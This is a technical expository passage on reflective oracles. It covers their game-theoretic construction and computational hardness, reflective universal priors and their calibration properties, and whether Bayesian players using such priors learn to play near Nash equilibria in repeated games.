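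A good example is the earlier program that calls the oracle about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. The list contains one query, about this program with threshold ½, and B is 2. The game has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 will be the oracle's probability x of returning 1, and two copy players, who must play 1 with the same probability as the main player.

The main player gets ½ for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if both copies play 0, and nothing otherwise. If the copies each play 1 with probability x, the main player gets (1 − x)² on average for playing 1, which is also the program's probability of outputting 1. So the main player prefers 1 when this probability is above ½ and 0 when it is below, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires. The game needs the copies because the program makes two independent calls, while the main player makes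 only one choice.

An auxiliary player ensures that, in equilibrium, each copy plays 1 with the same probability as the main player. The copy wins by matching the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player wins by matching the main player while differing from the copy. Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability 0.3 but the copy does so with probability 0.2. The auxiliary player wins with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 by playing 1 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 by playing 0, so it plays 1. The copy would then do best to play 1 every time, so this is not an equilibrium. If the copy instead plays 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player plays 0 and the copy would do best never to play 1, so this is not an equilibrium either.

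This game has five players, and in equilibrium the main player plays 1 with probability 0.293, as calculated earlier. Each query needs a main player, B copies and B auxiliary players, so a list of n queries needs n(2B + 1) players. For more complicated programs, the construction expresses the probability of outputting 1 as a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities and sets the payoffs to match the polynomial's terms.

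### Why no program can be a reflective oracle

No ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired accuracy. If one could, we could write a program that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle returns 1 to a call about this very program with threshold ½. The program outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. It makes no oracle calls and flips no coins, so its output is certain, and the oracle's answer must be certain too. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell a probability of 0 from a probability of 1, so the program always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the definition of a reflective oracle.

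L does not cause this problem because its call returns only one answer, which may be random, whereas the program in this argument obtains the probability of each answer.

### Approximating an oracle in the limit

Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds up the answers in stages. At stage k, it chooses an answer probability for each of the first k queries, using only multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the program in each of those queries for k steps, using these provisional answers. If those steps already guarantee that a program outputs 1 with probability above the query's threshold, the answer to that query has to be 1, and similarly for 0. If the answers pass this test, the algorithm refines them slightly and adds another query. If no refinement passes, it backtracks.

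Suppose the liar program L takes 20 steps to run. The search might provisionally set the oracle to always return 1 to the call about L, and no test would reject this before stage 20. At stage 20, the test rejects it because L nearly always outputs 0. Small refinements can't change an answer probability of 1 to ½, so the search must return to the point where it chose 1 and try another answer.

The search can't run out of options, because some reflective oracle exists and its answers, suitably rounded, pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, so the search revises each stage only finitely often. The answers it eventually keeps converge to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof, in contrast to the original, but it still relies on the original to show that a reflective oracle exists. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to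 larger alphabets and to oracles that use a single value of q for each program.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, since some contain arbitrary information about programs that never halt. But because a limit-computable one exists, no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle too. A program with access to that oracle could then use the solution to calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, and contradict them as before.

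### How hard are the finite cases?

For a finite list of queries like the one above, a program can search for an approximate equilibrium of the corresponding game, but the search may take a very long time. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes the relevant class of problems, PPAD, as those whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a fixed-point or similar argument but for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for all the others.

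Exact answers are even harder to find. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players with rational payoffs but FIXP-complete for three. FIXP is a class of problems about finding exact fixed points, which may be irrational. For example, the correct probability for the program that calls the oracle twice is 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational, so a computer can only approximate its decimal expansion.

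Finite games translate into oracle queries, so a fast general method for answering those queries would also find equilibria quickly. A different fixed-point argument would not avoid the difficulty, because finding fixed points is computationally equivalent to finding Nash equilibria, as *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) notes.

Tolerating small errors doesn't make the problem easy either. If the oracle could also randomise when a program's output probability was within 1/40 of the threshold, an agent choosing between two actions would lose at most 1/20 in expected utility. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) proves that a problem about competing firms is PPAD-hard, using the problem of finding equilibria to within 1/20 in many-player games with two actions per player.

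The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a computable version that only has to be right about programs that run within a time limit. Limiting each program separately fails, because a program could run for a while and then query the oracle about a continuation of itself that has exponentially more time. A chain of such queries could reveal the result of any computation that eventually halts. The post therefore requires every program in a chain to stay within the original limit, which leaves only finitely many possible queries to answer consistently.

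Such an oracle would still be powerful. Suppose a program guesses an n-bit solution to a puzzle at random and outputs 1 if the guess is right. The probability that it outputs 1 is at least 1/2ⁿ if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, so one call with a threshold between 0 and 1/2ⁿ is enough to determine whether a solution exists. A commenter thought the post's existence proof was not yet rigorous, but expected it to work.

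## Can a universal prior include the reasoner that uses it?

Solomonoff's prior is a mixture of all programs that generate bits, with more weight on those with short descriptions. A hypothesis usually gets the weight 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture dominates every hypothesis in its class, but its forecasts are only limit-computable. A world containing something that reacts to those forecasts may not be among the hypotheses.

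A predictor that runs its hypotheses can get stuck on one that never outputs its next bit. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes a simple repair that fails. An oracle supplies each hypothesis's next bit, or an arbitrary bit if there is none, so the predictor never gets stuck. But once the hypotheses can use the oracle too, one of them can contradict it, as Contrary contradicted Predict. A reflective oracle avoids this problem.

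### The reflective class

Given a fixed reflective oracle O, a hypothesis is now a program that takes the bits so far as input and outputs only the next bit, using coin flips and calls to O. The forum post *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that an oracle for single bits can then handle infinite sequences, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of each bit given the bits before it. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.9 at the start and 0.5 after a 1, it gives the string 11 a probability of 0.45.

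The reflective class is the set of these programs' completed distributions. Completion makes each one a proper distribution, even if its program never halts on some histories.

A program can list this class by listing all programs, because every program has a completed distribution. No ordinary program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, because their mixture would then be a computable predictor of the kind Putnam ruled out. Solomonoff and Levin avoided this problem by admitting distributions with missing probability, whereas completion fills in the missing probability.

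Wyeth and colleagues show that, for any reflective oracle O, the class contains every computable distribution. A predictor for the class could itself belong to it if a program with access to O can produce the predictor's forecasts.

### Drawing hypotheses at random

The predictor of Fallenstein and colleagues does this by rejection sampling. Given a history x, it works as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to the prior weights.
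2. It uses the oracle to find the probability that this hypothesis gives x, and keeps the hypothesis with that probability. Otherwise it returns to step 1.
3. It runs the hypothesis it has kept and outputs the resulting bit.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, "always 1" and a fair coin, each with weight ½, and the history is 11. The predictor keeps "always 1" every time it draws it, and keeps the fair coin a quarter of the time. It therefore ends up with "always 1" in 80% of cases and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires. The procedure is a program with access to O that halts with probability 1, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

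The method requires weights that a program can calculate to any accuracy. A comment on *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this excludes weights like 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length of a hypothesis's shortest description. A program can approximate these weights only from below, because it may always find a shorter description later.

If the weights add up to less than 1, the oracle's arbitrary completion can supply most of the forecast. Suppose they add up to 0.9, so that a program drawing hypotheses with these weights runs forever with probability 0.1 on each draw. After a long history, the chance that a draw produces a hypothesis that the predictor keeps might be only 0.001. The procedure then has about a 1% chance of ever producing a bit, and the oracle's arbitrary completion supplies the other 99% of the forecast.

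Meulemans and colleagues note that simpler, computable weights would be enough for the predictor to learn. The weights 1/2ᴷ give a better guarantee on the total loss. A program containing a table of a million entries is very long, but if a simple rule generates the table, K is small. With these weights, the predictor's total loss over the whole sequence exceeds that program's by at most K bits.

### Dividing by one's own probabilities

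Leike and colleagues proposed a different construction in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues worked it out for weights that a program can only approximate from below. Write w(h) for the weight of hypothesis h and h(x) for the probability it gives to x. The mixture is

m(x) = sum over all h of w(h) · h(x).

Bayes' rule gives the next bit b a probability of m(xb)/m(x), where xb is x followed by b. A program with access to O can approximate m(xb) from below by including more hypotheses and finding shorter descriptions. If it could approximate the two bits' probabilities from below, it could output each bit with the right probability. It would assign growing, non-overlapping parts of the interval from 0 to 1 to the two bits, draw a random number digit by digit, and output the bit whose part contains the number. But the estimate of the denominator m(x) rises too, so the estimated ratio may fall, and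 the program would then have to take back part of the interval, possibly after it had already output a bit.

The solution is to divide by a number that the oracle can supply to any accuracy. Let Q be the program under construction and Z its completed distribution. Given x, Q works as follows:

1. It obtains its own code.
2. It queries the oracle about Q at each earlier point in the history, and multiplies the completed probabilities to estimate Z(x).
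3. It approximates m(x0)/Z(x) and m(x1)/Z(x) from below.
4. It outputs 0 with the first probability and 1 with the second, and otherwise runs forever.

There is no regress in step 2, because Q only puts its own code into queries and never runs it.

Completion never lowers an output probability, so Z gives b a probability of at least m(xb)/Z(x) after the history x. Multiplying by Z(x) gives

Z(xb) = Z(x) · Z(b | x) ≥ m(xb) ≥ w(h) · h(xb)

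for every hypothesis h. Z therefore dominates the whole reflective class. It also belongs to the class, because it is the completed distribution of a program that uses O.

The probabilities in step 4 must not add up to more than 1. They sum to m(x)/Z(x), because every hypothesis in the class is a proper distribution. Z(x) must therefore be at least m(x). This holds at the start, when m is the total weight, which is at most 1, and Z is 1. The inequality above guarantees it at every later step. Z(x) is never zero, because some hypothesis gives x a positive probability.

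Here is the calculation with only two hypotheses, "always 1" with weight 0.5 and a fair coin with weight 0.3. The last column shows one choice the oracle could make.

| History | Q outputs 1 | Q outputs 0 | Q runs forever | Completed probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.896 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.92 |

Z(11) is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6, which is above m(11) = 0.575. Z gives a second 1 a probability of 0.80, whereas the Bayesian mixture would give it 0.885. This difference disappears if the weights add up to exactly 1. A program can then calculate the weights to any accuracy, the mixture itself belongs to the class, and Q is unnecessary.

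Meulemans and colleagues reach the same inequality without a program that refers to its own code. They build a chain of programs, each of which handles one more bit than the last and divides by completed probabilities that are already available. A final program counts the bits in the history and runs the corresponding program in the chain. So Q's access to its own code seems to be convenient but unnecessary, and the self-reference that the construction does need is in the oracle.

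### A world that outputs the less likely bit

Fallenstein and colleagues describe a world that always outputs the bit to which its predictor assigns the lower probability, and they remark that someone could do this to a real predictor. For Z, such a world is a program that queries the oracle about Q at the current history, with a threshold of ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer. This program always halts, so its distribution is one of Z's hypotheses, and Z learns to predict it.

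Suppose this hypothesis has weight 1/2²⁰. Whenever Z gives the next bit a probability other than exactly ½, the world outputs the less likely bit for certain, and Z loses more than one bit relative to the true hypothesis. Dominance limits the expected total loss to 20 bits, so the expected number of such rounds is below 20. After the last such round, Z's forecast is always exactly ½. The oracle can then randomise, and since Z's forecasts also converge to the world's actual probabilities, the oracle's answers must approach even odds.

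Laplace's rule never gave the correct bit a probability above ½ against a similar opponent. Z doesn't either, but in the long run no prediction is better, because the opponent's bits become fair coin flips.

### An oracle for the mixture itself

Meulemans and colleagues object to the role of completion in this prior. In the ordinary Solomonoff prior, a program that runs forever without output contributes nothing to the forecasts. In the reflective class, it contributes whatever the oracle assigns to it. An infinite loop is a short program, so it might have a weight of 1/16. If the oracle completes it to some complicated sequence, that sequence gets a weight of at least 1/16 even though it has no short description of its own. The learning guarantees still hold, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, so the damage is mainly to early forecasts, which are what a prior is for.

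Their alternative is the reflective universal inductor, or RUI. Its hypotheses are whole universes, programs that write one bit after another without any input. Before each bit, a program must first calculate a number N without using the oracle, and may then make at most N calls. For an oracle τ and prior weights w, let ρ be the weighted average of the distributions that these programs generate when they use τ. A query to τ specifies a bit b, a history x and a rational number p. The oracle is a RUI oracle if it meets two conditions for every such query:

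- If ρ(b | x) is above p, the oracle always returns 1.
- If ρ(b | x) is below p, the oracle always returns 0.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomise its answer. The mixture depends on the oracle τ, whose correct answers depend in turn on the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one RUI oracle exists for every universal set of weights that a program can approximate from below, including 1/2ᴷ. They leave open whether there is only one.

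Limiting the number of calls makes it fairly easy to prove that an oracle can be correct about the mixture it produces. The output probability of the earlier program, which repeated a call until it got a 1, jumped when the oracle changed slightly. If a program fixes the maximum number of calls before making any, the probability of each string varies continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities, and so do the mixture's forecasts. We can map each candidate oracle to the set of all oracles that would be correct about the mixture it produces. These sets are nonempty and convex, and continuity makes the map's graph closed. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives an oracle that is correct about its own mixture.

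The two kinds of oracle compare as follows:

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any program that uses the oracle | The next bit according to the mixture |
| Programs that run forever without output | Contribute an arbitrary forecast | Contribute nothing |
| Calls per output bit | Unlimited | At most a number fixed in advance |
| Possible priors | Many, with the same oracle | One for each oracle |

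Because the RUI leaves out the probability that completion would add, its probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Meulemans and colleagues suggest reading the missing part as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. Because of the limit on calls, an agent in such a universe can't plan optimally over an infinite future, although it can estimate the mixture's forecasts to any chosen accuracy.

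The RUI defines a prior by self-consistency more directly than a reflective oracle does, because the RUI's fixed point is the universal mixture itself. A reflective oracle's fixed point is a set of answers about all programs, and we still have to construct the prior afterwards.

### Rules that revise the predictor's forecasts

Kusum studies what Z gains as a predictor from belonging to its own class. The argument starts from a closure property, that if a program can calculate a distribution from Z's forecasts, that distribution is also in the reflective class, and so Z dominates it. For example, the program might forecast ½ after three ones in a row and otherwise copy Z. The proof uses an oracle that answers some queries at random, so two estimates of the same forecast may differ slightly. To keep them consistent, the proof stores each estimate and reuses it whenever the program needs that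 forecast.

Dominance limits the total amount by which a rule for revising Z's forecasts can improve them, and the limit depends only on the rule. A forecaster's loss is one bit when it gives probability ½ to what happens, two bits when it gives ¼, and so on. If the rule has a K-bit description, the revised forecasts' total loss on any sequence is at most K + C bits lower than Z's, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the sequence.

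This helps with patterns that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The true source may be outside the class, so dominance over the class doesn't directly guarantee that Z learns the rule. Kusum instead compares Z with a forecaster that copies Z on odd bits and predicts the repetition with certainty on even bits. By closure, Z dominates this forecaster. The two have the same loss on odd bits, and the copier has none on even bits, so Z's total loss on even bits is at most K + C. If this bound is 100 bits, Z gives the correct even bit a probability below ½ fewer than 100 times, and that probability converges to 1.

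The ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail at this task. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even bit repeats the previous one, but the odd bits depend on the prior's own forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the prior's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. The comparison with a copier doesn't work here because the ordinary prior's forecasts are only limit-computable, so a forecaster that copies them may not be in the prior's class.

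Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane also proved that the ordinary prior can learn such patterns without a reflective oracle if we normalise it so that its forecasts always add up to 1. They asked whether this extends to patterns that hold only with some probability, such as even bits that repeat the previous bit 90% of the time. Kusum answers yes for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

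### Partial models

The general result is about partial models, which give computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit after each history. The even-bit rule sets both bounds to the same value at even positions, and sets the lower bound to 0 and the upper bound to 1 at odd positions. A weather model might only restrict the chance of rain after a dry day to between 0.1 and 0.3.

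Many sources can be compatible with such a model, and they needn't be computable. Kusum bounds Z's expected error under each of them. If a K-bit program calculates the bounds of the permitted intervals, the expected sum of the squared distances between Z's forecasts and those intervals is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 × (K + C). If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss their interval by more than 0.1 is less than 3,500 over an infinite sequence.

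The proof compares Z with a forecaster that moves each of Z's forecasts to the nearest point of the permitted interval. When Z's forecast is in the interval, the two agree. When it is outside, the true probability lies at or beyond the point it moves to, so the moved forecast has a lower expected loss. The difference grows at least with the square of the distance moved. The forecaster's total advantage over Z is bounded, so the squared distances have a finite sum. A similar bound covers events that concern the next several bits together.

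### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of about 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian always expects to be calibrated, but that expectation is under the Bayesian's own prior. Kusum proves that Z is calibrated on every sequence, including those to which Z gives probability zero.

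Suppose Z repeatedly forecasts 0.7, but only 60% of those events happen. A rule that changes these forecasts to 0.6 would gain about 0.033 bits per forecast on average. It would be ahead by 100 bits after some 3,100 forecasts, and its lead would eventually exceed any bound, which closure and dominance rule out. The rule must work with Z's approximate forecasts, and a program can't confirm that a forecast is exactly 0.7. Kusum therefore uses rules whose weights fade out at the edges of a range of probabilities, much as the traders in a logical inductor adjust their orders gradually. The guarantee applies to any range in which the total weight of Z's forecasts grows without limit.

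Calibration prevents even an opponent outside the class from keeping Z confidently wrong, though such an opponent can make Z's forecasts uninformative. Suppose the opponent has Z's exact forecasts and always picks the less likely bit, or 0 in a tie. Z can't learn the resulting sequence, because it never gives the correct bit a probability above ½. But if Z's forecasts for 1 were above 0.55 infinitely often, 0 would follow every one of them, and Z would be badly calibrated. The same argument applies to forecasts below 0.45 and to any smaller margin around ½, so Z's forecasts must approach ½.

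### Recovering the class from one predictor

Closure means that the class contains everything a program can calculate from Z's forecasts. The converse would be that a program can calculate every distribution in the class from Z's forecasts. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee the converse. Kusum shows that two distributions can agree to within a factor of two on every string even though one contains information that no program could extract from the other.

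Kusum therefore modifies Z to store the whole class. Each history made up of zero or more ones followed by a single zero (0, 10, 110 and so on) can hold one number. To store a probability of 0.42, the modified predictor forecasts 1/3 + 0.42/3, or about 0.473, at the assigned history. Multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers the stored value. There are infinitely many such histories, so the predictor can store every forecast of every program in the class.

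A sequence passes through at most one of these histories, because its first zero occurs only once. The modification therefore changes at most one forecast on any sequence and lowers the probability assigned to that sequence by at most a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits. The new predictor still dominates the class and belongs to it, and the class consists of exactly the distributions that a program can calculate from the new predictor's forecasts. Whether the original Z already has this property is an open question.

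The encoding is artificial, since most of the information is in forecasts for histories that never happen. But it shows that one prior can determine its own hypotheses. These are the distributions that a program can calculate from the prior, and the prior dominates them all. The usual diagonal argument doesn't apply, because a program has to calculate the same distribution whichever approximations of the forecasts it receives. "Always output the less likely bit" fails this requirement when the forecast is ½, since one approximation may be slightly above ½ and another slightly below.

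### What remains idealised

Fallenstein and colleagues end with the caveat that the real world contains no reflective oracles. A real predictor reasoning about another will be uncertain about mathematical facts, including the results of the other's calculations. Z has no such uncertainty about programs that halt, because the oracle gives it their output probabilities to any desired accuracy.

With a limit-computable oracle of the kind that Wyeth and colleagues construct, the reflective prior Z gives limit-computable forecasts, as Solomonoff's prior does. But Sterkenburg's objection, that a computer still has to decide when to stop refining a forecast, applies to both.

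Z's class contains reasoners that use the same oracle O, whatever their weights. It need not contain a reasoner that uses a different reflective oracle, because the two oracles may complete the same program differently, and neither has to be computable from the other.

The bounds on Z's errors depend on K and C, which depend on the programming language we use to measure descriptions. Any given hypothesis has a very short description in some language and a very long one in another. Kusum's theorems don't give a value for C, so although they guarantee that Z's errors are limited, we can't use them to predict how many it will make before its forecasts become reliable.

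## Do reasoners with such priors learn to predict one another?

The prior Z gives positive weight to every reasoner that uses the same oracle, including reasoners that act on priors like Z. If two reasoners with such priors play a game that repeats forever, each has to predict an opponent that also bases its moves on predictions. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 what happens in such games if the players' priors are suitable, more than twenty years before anyone had a rich class of strategies to apply the theorem to.

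### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The players in the theorem know their own payoffs but not one another's strategies. They see every move, value later rounds less than earlier ones, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer also require each player's beliefs to give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies, a condition that a grain of truth guarantees.

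Suppose a player expects the opponent to toss a biased coin in every round and considers every bias equally likely. If the opponent plays heads with probability 0.3, the frequency of heads is certain to approach 0.3, but the player gave that exact limit probability zero, so the condition fails. The player still learns to predict the tosses, so the condition is stricter than prediction requires.

When the condition holds, the players' forecasts converge to the actual probabilities. For example, if a player gives the opponent's strategy a weight of 1/1024, dominance limits the player's expected total loss to 10 bits. If the opponent has two possible moves, the forecast is then wrong by more than 0.1 in fewer than 350 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

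Once the forecasts are accurate, each player responds optimally to roughly what the others do, so play should resemble a Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The theorem states that for every ε above 0, there is almost surely a round after which the probabilities of future play are close to those of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

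The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Suppose a player avoids a move for fear that the opponent would punish it forever, when the opponent would actually ignore it. Play is then the same as in an equilibrium where the threat is real. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that the proof uses this fact by changing the strategies in situations that play never reaches, so that they match the players' beliefs.

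### Strategies that use a reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues apply the theorem to the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a given reflective oracle. The construction of Z also works for strategies and produces one that dominates the class. Each player uses this strategy as a model of every opponent.

The players' best responses must also be in the class. A program can estimate the value of each action by planning far enough ahead, because discounting limits how much later rounds can matter. If each round is worth 90% as much as the one before, the rounds after the first 44 account for less than 1% of the total. But if two actions are equally good, a program could refine its estimates forever without finishing the comparison, so it chooses with a single oracle call instead, as described earlier.

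The class therefore contains a best response to the dominant strategy, and the dominant strategy gives that response positive weight. So Bayesian players in any known repeated game with computable payoffs eventually play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε above 0. They don't need to know one another's payoffs, but they all need the same oracle.

This 2025 result corrects a 2016 paper in which Leike and colleagues announced a solution to the "full grain of truth problem". Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. The earlier paper suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy the theorem's conditions, but did not construct the class of strategies or give a proof. It also wrongly claimed that all the players must know that the others are Bayesian. Its main convergence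 theorem was about unknown games and players who are not Bayes-optimal.

### Where the randomness comes from

The only equilibrium of repeated Matching Pennies is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round. But a Bayesian player never has a reason to randomise, because it always has a deterministic best response. If heads and tails are equally good, always playing heads is as good as tossing a coin.

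The oracle supplies the randomness, as it did in the one-round game. Take players who care only about the current round, and suppose Even's forecast gives Odd a probability above ½ of playing heads. Even's oracle call then returns heads with certainty. There are two possibilities:

- Odd's forecast gives heads a probability of at most ½, and so Odd loses at least one bit compared with someone who knew Even's strategy.
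- Odd's forecast gives heads a probability above ½, so Odd plays tails with certainty. Even gave tails a probability below ½ and loses more than one bit.

The same reasoning applies to every round in which either forecast differs from ½. If each player gives the other's strategy a weight of 1/2²⁰, their combined expected loss is at most 40 bits, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 40. After the last such round, both forecasts are exactly ½, and the oracle's answers approach even odds, as they did when Z faced a world that outputs the less likely bit.

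A player can't avoid randomising by adopting the rule "play heads if the actions are tied", because no program can use the oracle to confirm an exact tie. The rule is a best response, but it need not be in the class.

The theorem allows larger departures from even odds in a single round when players care about later rounds, because a very patient player could do badly in one round and still be within ε of the best possible total. Wyeth and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about nearly fair coin tosses to players who discount the future heavily.

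### Nachbar's theorem

Before reflective oracles, there was good reason to doubt that any rich class could work, because best responses to a varied set of strategies tend to be more complicated than the strategies themselves. Nachbar gives an example in which Matching Pennies players consider only three strategies possible: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. One best response for Even is to start with the side Even thinks Odd is more likely to play, and then copy Odd's first move forever. Similarly, Odd can start with the side Odd thinks Even is less likely to play, and then play the opposite of Even's first move forever. Neither strategy is among the three.

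Suppose their priors lead both players to start with heads. From round 2 on, Even plays heads and Odd plays tails, so Odd wins every round. Odd's first two moves rule out both constant strategies, which leaves Even certain that Odd is tossing a fair coin. Even therefore sees no reason to switch to tails.

Adding the new strategies to the list would only make the best responses more complicated again. Nachbar proves that a broad range of classes have this problem, in Matching Pennies and many other games. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the theorem as a conflict between four conditions:

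| Condition | What it requires | Reflective class |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | Players learn to predict each other if both use strategies in the class | Satisfies it |
| Caution and symmetry | Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping its actions, give another strategy in the class | Satisfies it |
| Purity | For each random strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only chooses actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed positive probability | Violates it |
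| Consistency | Each player has an approximate best response in the class | Satisfies it |

The proof for Matching Pennies begins with any deterministic strategy s available to Even. By symmetry, Odd's class contains a strategy that always plays the side that beats s. If Even used s against that strategy, Even would lose every round and, by learnability, would learn to expect further losses. Tossing a coin would then be better, so s is not a best response to Even's beliefs.

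Randomising doesn't help if purity holds. When a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that chooses only among the actions the random one might take. By purity, the class contains one of these deterministic strategies, but we have just shown that no deterministic strategy in the class is a best response.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) proves a related theorem about the strategies each player considers possible. If these strategies are varied enough, and the players learn to forecast play whenever both use such strategies, then neither player considers any of the opponent's best responses possible.

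The reflective class avoids the conflict because it contains a random strategy with no suitable deterministic counterpart. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a strategy from a list T₁, T₂, … of all programs that can use the oracle. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle about Tₜ's next move, with a threshold of ½, and plays the opposite of the answer.

If T₇ is deterministic, this strategy is certain to play the opposite of T₇'s move in round 7. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually chooses an action that the random strategy has no chance of choosing. The random strategy is also on the list, and in the round with its own number it does what the liar program L did, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin toss.

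Nachbar defends purity by arguing that a random strategy is more complicated than some deterministic version of it. Given a strategy that sometimes tosses a coin, we can replace each toss with a fixed choice. This argument is convincing for ordinary programs, whose coin tosses are visible in the code, but it fails for the reflective class, where the randomness may come from the oracle's answers. A program could try to estimate the random strategy's probabilities and play the more likely action, but if both actions were equally likely, its choice could depend on random answers from the oracle, and it would not be deterministic either.

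Small amounts of randomness would not be enough to avoid the theorem. Nachbar shows that it still holds if players who intend to use deterministic strategies make occasional random mistakes.

Another reply is to weaken learnability, which requires players to learn to predict even strategies that no rational player would use. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. The forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with partial models, as another possible way around the problem.

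### Payoffs drawn at random

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about the players' priors and allow any method of learning from observed moves. In their version of Matching Pennies, the players compete for snacks and drinks, and each player knows only their own tastes. Foster and Young model these tastes by adding a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins.

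Suppose Even gets 1 + e for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. Even is indifferent between heads and tails only if Even's forecast gives Odd a probability of exactly 1/(2 + e) of playing heads. If e is 0.05, this is about 0.488. For players who care only about the current round, the argument is:

1. If both players choose their moves with certainty, at least one of them has made a bad forecast, because the loser would have switched after a good one.
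2. If both forecasts are good, at least one player must therefore be randomising.
3. A perfectly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent.
4. A learning rule gives one forecast after each finite history, and there are only countably many finite histories. Only countably many values of e could therefore ever make Even indifferent, and the random draw has probability zero of hitting any of them. The same applies to Odd.

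With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young use a lenient definition of learning to predict. A player may keep making bad forecasts, as long as they become rare enough for the average squared error to approach zero.

Patient players are harder to analyse because their later moves may depend on earlier ones, so indifference is no longer a simple equation in the payoffs. Foster and Young prove that good forecasts would still require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that the set of payoffs that allow this has probability zero. They also show that play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

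Wyeth and colleagues reply that the players in their theorem are programs with computable payoffs, not arbitrary real ones. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a continuous distribution gives them a total probability of zero. Foster and Young's theorem has exceptions of probability zero, so the two results are compatible.

For computable payoffs, the oracle can make a player exactly indifferent between two actions. The players' prior includes programs that never halt, and the oracle can complete their probabilities in different ways. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this lets it shift the forecasts enough to make the two actions' values exactly equal. If e is 0.05, for example, Even's forecast could be exactly 1/2.05.

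Much of Foster and Young's point still holds despite this reply. If we fix the oracle first and then draw the payoffs from a continuous distribution, their theorem applies, and prediction fails with probability 1. Computable payoffs are exceptions, and some are as close as we like to the ones drawn, but the probability of drawing them is 0. We could instead choose the oracle after the draw and encode the payoffs in it, since reflective oracles can contain almost any information. The players' forecasts would then depend on payoffs that were supposed to be private.

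The impossibility also depends on perfect rationality. A player who randomises whenever two actions are nearly equal in value doesn't need an exact tie and loses very little value. For real players, this is probably a more useful way around the impossibility than an oracle that arranges ties.

Even if the players can't predict each other, their play may look like an equilibrium to an observer. Foster and Young give the example of fictitious play, in which each player assumes the opponent will choose each action as often as in the past, and responds optimally. In Matching Pennies, the long-run frequency of each action approaches one half, although the players typically don't randomise. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that when players have private information, we should look for an equilibrium in their beliefs instead of their actual strategies.

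### Unknown games

A player might not know the rules of the game, or even that there are other players. Wyeth and colleagues model each of this player's hypotheses as an environment that covers everything outside the player, including any opponents. The hypothesis class contains every environment that a program can generate with the oracle.

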